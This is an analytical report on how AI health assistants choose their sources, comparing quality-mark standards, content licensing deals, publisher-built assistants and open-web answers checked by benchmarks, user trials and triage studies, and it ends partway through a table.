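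Most of the ten criteria in the Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024) are about how an organization works. It must name a person accountable for quality, document its production process, train its staff, record conflicts of interest, use up-to-date evidence and test its information with users. It must also document any use of AI in producing that information.

An applicant first compares its procedures with the criteria. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) then assesses those procedures and writes an action plan. The organization can display the mark once it has carried out the plan, and PIF starts the next review after nine months (PIF, 2024).

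For its first few years, the scheme assessed procedures without routinely inspecting finished leaflets and web pages. PIF began those inspections in April 2024, after a pilot. It randomly selects members that have held the mark for at least two years, and a valid complaint can also prompt an inspection. The member lists everything it has produced under the mark since its last assessment, and PIF picks up to three items. The member then has 48 hours to upload its evidence.

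The Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK certification for organisations* lists annual fees of £600 to £3,780 for nonprofits, depending on turnover. Companies pay £660 to £4,200, and the largest negotiate a price. PIF runs the mark on a nonprofit basis but depends on fees from the organizations it judges. In a 2025 survey, eight in ten certified organizations told PIF that the mark had improved or transformed their information. These organizations know their own work well, but they also have a reason to praise a mark they display.

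*Setting standards for patient information*, from the Patient Information Forum (PIF), quotes one of the certified companies, the drug maker Pfizer UK, in support of the scheme. YouTube's rules would exclude a Pfizer channel because of Pfizer's commercial interest, whatever procedures the company followed. Both organizations publish their standards, but PIF treats a commercial interest as something a publisher can manage.

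### One charity's page

The British charity Epilepsy Action announced its PIF TICK in *We are now a 'trusted information creator'* (2021). The page is a news item and gives no medical advice, so an assistant's makers should find it easy to assess against NAM's principles.

The 2023 sequel covers British charities, which the 2021 principles don't. It treats organizations differently if an established body has already vetted them, so the assessors would first have to decide whether the PIF TICK counts as such vetting. The mark is more relevant to health information than a hospital's accreditation is, but charities pay for it.

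The page shows a publication date of November 12, 2021, and an update on September 27, 2022, so it meets the requirement for a clear date. The same attribute requires the publisher to try to keep its content current, and the last update is now more than four years old. That hardly matters for a news item but would matter a great deal on a page about the risks of an epilepsy drug in pregnancy, and the principles set no maximum age for either.

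Objectivity is harder to judge, because the page both informs readers and promotes the charity. Burstin and colleagues thought that rejecting outright the material charities use for fundraising "could be needlessly punitive", but a stricter assessor could reasonably mark the page down.

Much of the standard covers things that readers and web crawlers can't see, such as whether someone reviewed the text before publication or how the charity handles its funders. The assessors would have to ask for documents or trust that PIF had read them.

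The page describes the PIF TICK as "the UK's only quality mark for print and online health information". HONcode, which certified websites in many countries, was still operating in November 2021. The claim is right if it means the only British mark, or the only one that also covers print, but doubtful if it means the only mark a British health website could display. The ambiguity is minor, but the charity had just passed its assessment, and someone still had to compare the sentence with other facts to notice the problem.

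The last judgment is how to combine the attributes. Another charity might show all eight scientific attributes, five of the seven for transparency, and one of the four for objectivity. It would have 14 of the 19 overall, or 74%, which is a clear preponderance. But it would fail if an assessor required a majority under each principle, because it has only 25% for objectivity. So two companies could apply the same principles honestly and admit different sources.

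### Good process and wrong claims

A publisher can follow every procedure and still print a wrong dose. Inspections would catch few such errors. Suppose a charity has produced 60 items since its last assessment, three of them contain a serious mistake, and PIF inspects three at random. The chance that it picks even one of the faulty items is

1 − (57/60 × 56/59 × 55/58) ≈ 14%.

The inspector would then have to notice the mistake, even though the inspection mainly checks whether the charity followed its process. Official guidance like NICE's has usually had closer scrutiny.

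Members of HIFA debated this weakness after HONcode closed. Zielinski (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (3)*, found it amazing that no scheme guarantees the accuracy of health information. Krichel (2023) asked in reply who would own such a scheme, and whether it would hold back science, which advances by challenging accepted information. Another message in the thread defended a source's provenance as the best guide available, because a good source is likely to be about as good as one can get.

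Kington and colleagues defend this approach more carefully. They call a source's credibility "by no means a guarantee", but they consider it infeasible to check every piece of health information online, so they start by judging publishers. They also point out that official bodies make mistakes. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were slow to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and the CDC withdrew three pieces of guidance on the virus that fell short of its own scientific standards. Restricting an assistant to official sources would not have avoided those errors, but a standard that requires public corrections at least makes them easier to find.

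This supports using a process standard as a first filter, but not as the only check. Kington and colleagues want platforms to add spot checks of the content itself, using software and human experts, and suggest giving the work to an independent body that no single platform funds. A source that no longer meets the standard would publicly lose its status. YouTube periodically reassesses accepted channels and can remove them from its health features, but its rules don't commit it to announcing removals.

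## The case for licensing content from named institutions

An AI company can pick a few institutions with strong reputations and pay to use their material. Judging thousands of publishers against a standard is slow, and it still limits the assistant to what those publishers have put on the open web.

Supporters of licensing argue that a contract can give an AI company the full text of medical papers. Many journals charge for access, so a web search may find only the abstract. Suppose a drug prevented heart attacks in a trial that excluded people with kidney disease, but the abstract doesn't mention the exclusion. An assistant that has only the abstract could recommend the drug to someone with kidney disease. A contract can also require the publisher to send each revision as it appears, and the AI company to drop a withdrawn page within, say, a day. And it can permit the assistant to reprint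 whole passages, which copyright law otherwise restricts.

The contract also pays the people who write the guidance. Doctors and editors have to review health pages and keep them current, and many publishers cover the cost with subscriptions or advertising. A reader who gets the answer from an AI may never open the page. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, cites a Stanford report that found Google's AI summaries in 92% of searches about symptoms. If publishers lose enough readers this way, they will have less money to keep their pages accurate, and the AI's sources will get worse. A license fee replaces some of the lost income. This argument matters less for bodies such as NICE, which taxpayers largely fund.

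Dominic King, the vice president of health at Microsoft AI, wants Copilot's answers to be closer to what a medical practitioner would give, according to Digital Health Insights' *Microsoft, Harvard Med partner for access to health info in Copilot* (2025). He said this depends partly on "sourcing that material from the right places."

The parties have published so little of their contracts that it is hard to tell how far the deals deliver these benefits. The deals also use the institutions' material in quite different ways.

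### How Harvard's articles reach Copilot users

Harvard confirmed in October 2025 that its medical school had licensed consumer health content to Microsoft for a fee, Reuters reported in *Harvard Medical School licenses consumer health content to Microsoft* (2025). The content covers specific diseases and wellness topics and comes from the school's consumer division, Harvard Health Publishing. The deal expands one from 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Harvard’s health division supports AI-powered medical learning*.

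Copilot users see the content most directly on answer cards, which experts write in advance. Copilot shows a card alongside the answer its model generates, and Tolmachev and colleagues describe the two as separate. A card can repeat the experts' words exactly, so the model can't garble them, but it can only address a question its writers anticipated. In nearly one in five of the conversations Tolmachev and colleagues analyzed, people described their own symptoms, asked about their own test results or wanted help managing a condition. A card on high potassium can explain what the test measures, but not whether one of a particular patient's four medicines is responsible. Microsoft tells users of Copilot Health that they "may sometimes" see Harvard's content, but doesn't say how often.

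Copilot may also retrieve Harvard's articles when it answers a question. Microsoft (2025) lists Harvard Health and *The Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) among the sources Copilot relies on, "all ranked by credibility and popularity." The articles would then support Copilot's answer, but Harvard's experts would not have written or checked the sentences the user reads.

Digital Watch reports a third use, in which Microsoft trains Copilot on the articles. Microsoft's descriptions mention only cards and sources, so Digital Watch may be using "train" loosely. If Harvard corrects an article, Microsoft could replace a card or a stored passage far more easily than it could retrain a model.

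Microsoft also had a commercial reason for the deal. Reuters describes it as part of a strategy to depend less on OpenAI, whose models run much of Copilot. The choice of partner therefore wasn't purely a judgment about medical quality, though this doesn't make Harvard's articles any worse.

### A model that the Mayo Clinic will own

Under an agreement, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, are training a model on medical records, research and the expertise of Mayo's clinicians, according to CNN's *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (2026). Mayo says it has anonymized the patient data. Mayo has already built smaller models for narrower jobs, such as detecting heart disease.

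Mayo will own the new model, and its clinicians will test it for accuracy before anyone else uses it. The partners then hope to put it into tools for Mayo's clinicians and an assistant on the hospital's patient portal, which could explain a diagnosis or likely next steps in treatment. Mayo might also license the model to other hospitals. The model could improve Copilot's health answers too, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects it to take "many years" to become accurate enough for high-stakes questions and consumer use, so the deal is not yet evidence about the answers the public gets.

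A model can learn things from patient records that guidelines leave out, such as what tends to happen to patients who have three diseases at once. But records are much harder to cite than an article, because readers can't open the thousands of anonymized records that shaped an answer. Mayo could add retrieval to give readers sources to check.

Ownership gives Mayo more responsibility than Harvard has taken on. If the model gives bad advice on Mayo's portal, Mayo will have supplied the data, tested the model and shown it to its own patient. Harvard can reasonably claim that it is responsible only for its articles.

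### OpenEvidence and the medical journals

OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its sources include JAMA, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *Nature*, according to Apple, which is working with the company on a study. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) adds that some of OpenEvidence's journal material may not be available to other AI platforms. If so, the company has the kind of access that supporters of licensing want.

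ABC News says the tool was trained on this material. Apple says the tool's answers link to the peer-reviewed papers behind them, which suggests that it also retrieves papers when someone asks a question. Apple's announcement doesn't give the terms of OpenEvidence's agreements with the journals, including whether they cover every article in full and whether a competitor could buy the same access. Microsoft also lists JAMA among Copilot's sources, though Copilot may be using only what JAMA makes free to read.

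Licensing journals differs from licensing guidance. A paper reports one team's findings to other researchers. Peer reviewers check its methods and reasoning, but a NICE committee decides whether patients should change what they do, after comparing many papers, some of which will have conflicting findings. An assistant that answers from the journals has to do part of the committee's work itself in a few seconds.

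### The Apple Health AI Usage Study

Only health professionals have full access to OpenEvidence, but Apple is now testing a version with the public. Apple announced the study at a health conference in Las Vegas on November 15, 2026. Up to 200,000 people in the United States can join if they are at least 21 and have an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) reports that the study will run for more than 12 months.

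Participants download an app and ask it everyday health questions. OpenEvidence supplies the medical material, and Apple's technology turns it into plain language, according to ABC News. Participants can also share data from their phones, such as heart rate, sleep and lab results. Someone who asks how to improve their resting heart rate could then get advice based on their readings. The app tries to detect worrying questions and may suggest contacting a clinician.

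Participants can rate the answers and complete monthly surveys. Apple wants to learn what makes people trust an answer, how good the answers are, whether people understand them and what people then do about their health. It will also look at whether personal data make the answers more relevant and whether the app helps people prepare for appointments.

Apple's announcement describes no comparison group, and a large sample can't make up for that. Suppose all 200,000 people respond and 80% report that they understood their answers. The margin of error from sampling would be tiny:

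1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0018,

or about 0.2 percentage points. But the same people might have understood an ordinary chatbot just as well, so the 80% would not show that medical journals had helped. Apple could find out by randomly giving some participants answers based on the journals and others answers based on the open web, with the same model writing both. Groups of 2,000 would usually be enough to tell 80% from 84%.

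Comparing participants who share their phone data with those who don't would be a poor substitute, because people who volunteer their lab results probably differ from the rest in other ways. People who still fill in surveys after a year will also tend to be those who like the app.

Apple's study could still be useful because it examines how people interact with chatbots. ABC News cites Oxford research from February 2026 in which chatbots working alone identified the medical condition in nearly 95% of test cases, while members of the public using chatbots got the right answer less than 35% of the time. Much of the failure seems to happen in that interaction, where better source material might not help.

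Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a different argument for the approach in Apple's announcement. He says that if patients and doctors use versions of the same trustworthy tool, patients will arrive better prepared and their conversations with doctors will go better. This is plausible, but a doctor who consults the same tool as the patient is less likely to catch its mistakes.

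Apple promises not to train models on the study data, and OpenEvidence deletes each question and answer within 24 hours, according to Technopolis News. Deleting them protects privacy but makes corrections harder. If a journal retracts a paper in March, OpenEvidence will have no record of who got an answer based on it in January. Apple could warn those people only if it had kept the answers itself.

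Apple also has a commercial interest in the results. According to *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), the company could use them to develop products. Apple hasn't said whether similar answers will appear in Siri or its Health app.

### Publishers that build their own assistants

Instead of licensing its articles, a publisher can build an assistant on them, as legal publishers have done for lawyers. Fullspan Health, which owns Healthline, Healthgrades, Medical News Today and Psych Central, has done this for consumers. Its Healthline AI uses only medically reviewed material from the company's sites, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Fullspan Health debuts Healthline AI companion to connect consumers to medical content*. It also directs people to health care providers.

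This gives Fullspan more control than a contract would. It can correct an article, update the search index and fix the assistant's instructions without asking another company. It also keeps its readers and any revenue they bring.

The obvious weakness of a publisher's assistant is its limited coverage. Healthline AI launched with content on type 2 diabetes alone. Fullspan plans to add other conditions and eventually offer the assistant to all 63 million of its monthly users, but it will still be limited to what Fullspan has published. A person with an unfamiliar symptom would have to guess which publisher's assistant to ask.

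In Healthline's own consumer research, nearly 70% of respondents expected to trust such an assistant more than ChatGPT. That suggests the brand is valuable, which would help a publisher negotiating a license, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

### What the fees may influence

Critics can object that contracts favor famous institutions with good lawyers. The Multiple System Atrophy Trust may have the best page on its disease, but an AI company has little reason to negotiate with a small charity over a few dozen pages when one deal with Harvard can cover hundreds of common topics.

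In the Harvard deal, Microsoft pays the publisher, so Harvard isn't buying a place in Copilot. The way Microsoft pays could still affect how often people see Harvard's work. Suppose Microsoft showed a Harvard card for 2% of the 50 million health questions it handles each day, or a million cards a day. At one cent per card, it would pay $3.65 million a year and would save money whenever it showed a free government page instead. Under a flat annual fee, an extra card would cost nothing, so Microsoft would have a reason to show one wherever it roughly fit. Neither incentive depends on which page answers the question best.

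Harvard and Microsoft haven't made clear which arrangement they chose. The public knows who signed the deal, broadly what it covers and that Microsoft pays. When the deal was announced, Digital Health Insights called the details scarce, and Microsoft's later descriptions of Copilot's health answers give no price, duration, exclusivity terms or correction rights. Mayo and Microsoft have disclosed who will own their model and who will test it first. They declined to tell CNN how much they are spending, though Suleyman called their commitments to each other "very material."

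Licensing fees can also compromise an institution's impartiality. Harvard's researchers are among the people best qualified to evaluate Copilot, and Microsoft now pays their university. Mayo has warned the public that mainstream chatbots can give inaccurate health information. The warning may well be right, but Mayo now hopes to license a model of its own.

Defenders can reasonably say that licensing doesn't shut out other publishers, at least in Copilot, whose generated answers draw on thousands of sources besides Harvard. Harvard does get a more prominent place than most. Microsoft could reduce the worry about exclusivity by publishing the terms of its Harvard deal and offering them to any publisher that meets the National Academy of Medicine's principles.

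### A trusted name beside unreviewed text

A brand may also lend credibility to words that its experts never saw. The table shows how far expert review extends in each product.

| What the user reads | Who or what writes it | What experts have reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Health card in Copilot | Experts | The card itself |
| Copilot's generated answer | A model | The organizations it prioritizes as sources |
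| Answer from the planned Mayo model | A model | The model's performance in tests |
| Answer in Apple's study app | OpenEvidence's and Apple's technology | The cited papers |
| Answer from Healthline AI | A model | The articles it draws on |

Only the card shows the user text that experts wrote. Someone who asks Copilot about a rash might see a careful Harvard card on poison ivy next to a generated paragraph that recommends the wrong cream. Microsoft is right to present the card as a separate source, but a worried person reading on a phone may still think Harvard recommended the cream.

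The risk is greater in Apple's app because the material is rewritten twice. OpenEvidence condenses the papers for clinicians, and Apple's technology then simplifies the result for the public. Either stage could turn "reduced the risk in adults with a previous stroke" into "reduces the risk of stroke". The link to the journal would still work, and few participants would read the paper closely enough to notice the change.

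Defenders of licensing can point out that an unlicensed assistant also cites famous journals, whose publishers have no contract under which to complain. A license could let a publisher inspect samples of the answers that use its name and demand changes. This would be a strong advantage over open search, but neither Harvard nor Microsoft has announced such a right.

### Publishers that also sell advertising

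Some health publishers earn money from the companies whose products and services they write about. When Fullspan launched Healthline AI, its chief business officer, Christine Maguire, promised "pharma and health marketers" a conversational product with health-specific safeguards. The assistant may well give sound advice about diabetes, but a drug maker that advertises with Fullspan has a stake in how the assistant compares its drug with a cheaper one. Restricting the assistant to a closed library offers no protection if advertisers have already influenced the articles in it.

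General assistants face the same problem. In November 2026 WebMD Ignite, a sister business of the health website WebMD, began offering to run advertising campaigns in ChatGPT for American hospital groups. Pennic reports that WebMD Ignite plans the campaigns, tests different messages and helps choose which areas and kinds of conversation to target. An academic medical center has started a campaign for its cardiology services. Pennic does not mention a license for WebMD's articles.

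A hospital can now be both a source and an advertiser in the same assistant. A person who asks about chest pain after exercise could get an answer that cites a hospital's web page and later see an advertisement for that hospital's heart clinic. The citation would make the advertisement more persuasive, even if the advertisement had no effect on the answer.

OpenAI's rules address the most direct conflicts of interest. The company decides which hospitals can advertise and approves each advertisement. ChatGPT labels advertisements and shows them apart from its answers, which advertisers can't influence. Advertisers don't see users' conversations, and OpenAI bars advertisements from sensitive personal discussions of health. Outsiders could partly test whether advertising affects answers by asking ChatGPT the same heart questions in cities with and without a hospital's advertising campaign and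 counting how often it mentions that hospital.

Subscriptions are another way to pay for health answers. Microsoft has limited the preview of Copilot Health to American adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365, which excludes people who can't or won't pay. It promises not to use subscribers' health information to target ads. OpenAI's protections cover more people, but OpenAI can change the policies behind them, and it had already eased some restrictions on health care providers before WebMD Ignite launched its service.

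## The case for the open web and testing answers instead of sources

Supporters of the open web care more about an assistant's answers than about its sources, which official guidance, published standards and licenses all control. They would let a strong general model search everything, and they would test its answers on a large scale and fix the faults they find.

Supporters of the open web argue that the leading models have already learned most official guidance. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested eight models on PubHealthBench, which measures knowledge of British public health guidance. The top three each scored at least 85 out of 100, so the researchers dropped the test because it was too easy to show differences between strong models.

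A model with a search engine can also compare sources. If it reads both an outdated government page on deposits and the newer law, it may detect the conflict.

Many mistakes also happen after a system has found a good source, as when ClinicBot misapplied the range for prediabetes. Vetting the document could not have prevented that mistake, but testing the answers could have caught it. General models have beaten specialized clinical tools in some head-to-head tests, so better documents don't guarantee better answers.

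### How OpenAI built ChatGPT's health features

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, at first for a small group of users. They could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask how their cholesterol was changing. Using these records is a form of grounding, but they contain facts about the user, not medical guidance.

Early users had more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside the separate space, so when OpenAI opened the feature to American adults in July, it let ChatGPT use the connected records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission each time.

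OpenAI's announcements emphasize having doctors judge answers and describe no approved list of medical sources. By January, more than 260 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI's researchers turn this feedback into grading criteria that cover, for example, how urgently an answer should send someone to a clinician.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison of the company's models with doctors. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and communication. It also found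 that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context it needed.

This is good evidence that a general model can write a better answer than a doctor with a web browser. But OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product, and the panel judged only the text, without observing whether a patient would understand it or act on it.

OpenAI also monitors health answers in everyday use, and reports that the share with at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. If the starting rate was 10%, a billion answers would still include 29 million with a possible error, or 2.9 million if it was 1%. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so even a low rate affects many people.

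### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main public test is HealthBench, which it built with 262 physicians. It contains 5,000 conversations, some written by people and others by AI models posing as patients or clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, and some came from people trying to make models fail.

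Each conversation ends with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation, averaging about ten criteria and totaling 48,562. Meeting a criterion earns up to 10 points, or a penalty if the criterion describes something harmful, according to TechRound. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and whether the answer follows instructions, according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

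Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is then

score = (points earned − penalties) / (maximum points available).

Suppose the hiker asks about a poison ivy rash that is spreading toward one eye. The checklist might give 10 points for advising prompt medical care, 6 for explaining that the rash itself isn't contagious, 5 for asking about swelling or trouble breathing, and 4 for advising the hiker to wash any clothes that touched the plant. It might deduct 8 for suggesting a friend's leftover steroid tablets. An answer that advises prompt care, explains that the rash isn't contagious and suggests the tablets would score (10 + 6 − 8)/25, or 32%. If it didn't suggest the tablets, it would score 64%.

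An answer's source doesn't affect its score unless a physician wrote a criterion about sources. Unlike a faithfulness score, this score can penalize omissions. But an average can hide a dangerous sentence. An answer that suggests the tablets but meets every other criterion would score 17/25, or 68%, higher than the safe answer's 64%.

OpenAI wrote the test, trained the grader and sells a product that the test evaluates. Outsiders can at least run HealthBench themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* provides code for the full test, a harder subset and a subset of criteria on which physicians agreed.

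### Where current models stand

InclusionMed dropped HealthBench because it no longer separates models well. When InclusionMed ran the same eight models on it, the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points, although the models ranged from GPT-6 Astra to much smaller ones.

They kept HealthBench Professional, a harder test that uses 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. It adjusts scores for length because a long answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 63.4% for that model, 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Physicians' answers scored 43.7%, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*.

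These scores are better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe. An answer loses points for omitting things that other physicians wanted to see, even though a busy doctor may leave them out for good reason. So the scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra gets 37% of ordinary questions wrong, or that doctors get most of them wrong.

The ranking also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, but it gives a quarter of the weight to office-style work and only a tenth to avoiding invented facts. Both tests mostly concern professional work. The InclusionMed researchers started with 388 candidate benchmarks, and none of the five they chose was designed mainly for patients and the public.

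On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models did worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. The median pass rate was 66%. Clinicians usually know which details to supply but patients may not, so this finding matters for the public too.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people use these models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, starting from NICE's summaries for clinicians. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options was best: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each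 case.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searched the open web before answering. The fourth group, the control, could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

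The gap that ABC News reported is between models given the scenarios directly and people using those models for the same scenarios. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while the people did so in fewer than 34.5%.

| Model | Working alone, named a relevant condition | In conversation with a participant, mentioned one | Working alone, chose the right service |
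|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation (the middle column), the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, 26 points less than when they worked alone. The main reason for the drop seems to be that participants left things out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later.

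Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and the conditions they listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

Better source documents would do little about either loss. A model with access to every NICE guideline still can't account for a stiff neck that the patient hasn't mentioned, and a correct suggestion is of little use if the patient picks another one. A chatbot that asked better questions and explained which possibility mattered most would probably have helped more.

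The trial doesn't show that sources are unimportant, though. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases, and their advice was inconsistent. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Official guidance with a clear rule about sudden, severe headaches might have prevented that.

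The control group's results are also awkward for supporters of chatbots. People in this group did their own searching, often on the NHS website. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, although these figures imply that fewer than half of their responses named one. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right service.

The models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. They may also be better at asking questions, where the older ones most needed to improve. But Bean and colleagues warn that higher benchmark scores won't necessarily help real users. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real users. A model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the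 time, and its results for each scenario did not predict how people would do.

This weakens the case for relying on benchmarks such as HealthBench, but not the case for testing answers. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, calls for tests with diverse, real users, similar to the trials required for new medicines.

### Testing whether ChatGPT recognizes an emergency

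In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases soon after its launch. They varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance, and collected 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

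ChatGPT recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, or 52%. All 64 answers came from versions of two cases, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of its error rate for emergencies in general.

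ChatGPT's asthma answers resemble the failures of closed libraries. They correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT's suicide warnings were also inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results.

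In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues objected that the test forced ChatGPT to pick a letter and barred it from asking questions. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

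They then ran six models on the original 60 cases, and the advantage of free text disappeared. For the four emergency cases, 17% of answers were not urgent enough in the original format, compared with 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. In each of those free-text errors, the model advised seeing someone the same day. The graders counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no same-day option.

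This is a problem for anyone who wants to approve assistants by testing their answers. If a regulator set the maximum error rate at 20%, the same model could pass or fail depending on whether the test made it choose a lettered answer. Even if an assistant's makers ignore official guidelines when choosing its sources, they will probably need them to decide which answers are correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, based their correct answers partly on 85 citations to guidelines.

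More recent results are better, at least for breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models on patients' respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3%, and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5's rate was 8%.

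### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

The best-known evidence against open-web answers concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that one of these summaries had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could increase patients' risk of dying (Stuff, 2026). The Guardian also found wrong information about cancer tests for women.

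Another summary answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* quotes The Guardian describing the answer as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the wrong range and decide they were healthy. The OECD's database of AI incidents records the errors under *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026).

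Google said it works to make broad improvements, and it turned off AI Overviews for certain medical searches. That protects people who type those searches, but patients can ask about the same blood test in many different ways. The episode also casts doubt on the idea that testing will catch errors, since journalists found these errors after the summaries had reached the public.

The Guardian's examples don't give an error rate, because reporters look for failures and don't sample searches at random. The examples also don't show that bad websites were to blame. The liver test ranges could have come from a reputable laboratory's page that explained who they applied to. Advice to eat less fat is sensible for many people, and a summary could have taken it from a good page that wasn't about pancreatic cancer.

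For the same reason, a count of the sites that an assistant cites can't show whether its answers are right. GPT-4o's wrong answer about ibuprofen cited a real study, and Wikipedia did better than every certified site on statins. A count can still show whether an assistant cites health agencies more often than marketing blogs. Readers who want to check an answer also need a source they can trust. But an auditor would also have to read the cited pages and compare them with the answer.

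### Where the four positions disagree

Supporters of official guidance, published standards and licensing expect better sources to produce more accurate answers, while supporters of the open web expect more from strong models and testing. The open web's clearest advantage is its coverage, but that also lets an assistant answer questions it should decline. The two sides also disagree about staleness. Someone has to keep a library or licensed collection up to date, while a live search can find a new law immediately but may also return a page about the old one. Finally, they disagree about who should decide what the public relies on: a government body, the group that wrote a standard, a famous institution with a contract, or an AI company that may also have written the test.

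## Whether vetted sources make health answers more accurate

Researchers can test this fairly directly by asking the same model a question twice, once with retrieved documents and once without, and having experts grade both answers without knowing which is which. Comparing two finished products is less informative about the effect of sources, because the products usually also differ in model, instructions and answer length.

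### The same model with and without retrieval

Kim and colleagues ran this test on an unusually large scale. They gave 200 questions, half of them from patients, to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the retrieved passages, the citations and the 800 answers. The doctors who graded the answers saw all four responses to each question in random order, with the reference lists removed so they couldn't easily tell which answers had used retrieval.

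Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o (12 fewer out of 200) and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share that included every needed fact also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

This count is strict, since one false statement is enough to fail a whole answer. When statements were counted individually, GPT-4o's factuality fell by only 1.6 points, and the graders agreed only moderately on what was true. The study is therefore weak evidence that retrieval does harm, but decent evidence that ordinary retrieval gave these models no large benefit. It also wasn't a test of official guidance, because guidelines made up very little of the collection, which was mostly PubMed and Wikipedia.

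Much of the trouble was in the search, which returned mostly irrelevant passages and found nothing relevant for 31% of the questions. It worked better on patients' questions than on exam questions. For patients' questions, 28.1% of the passages were relevant, and together they covered 53.6% of the needed facts, compared with 15.5% and 27.8% for exam questions. Even so, the search found no relevant passage for a quarter of the patients' questions.

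The models then used the search results poorly. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and more than half of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Kim and colleagues traced each needed fact. The table gives GPT-4o's completeness scores, with half credit for facts the answer partly covered. The shares of needed facts are calculated from the study's coverage figures.

| Needed fact | Share of needed facts | Completeness without retrieval | Completeness with retrieval |
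|---|---|---|---|
| In a passage that GPT-4o cited | 30.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
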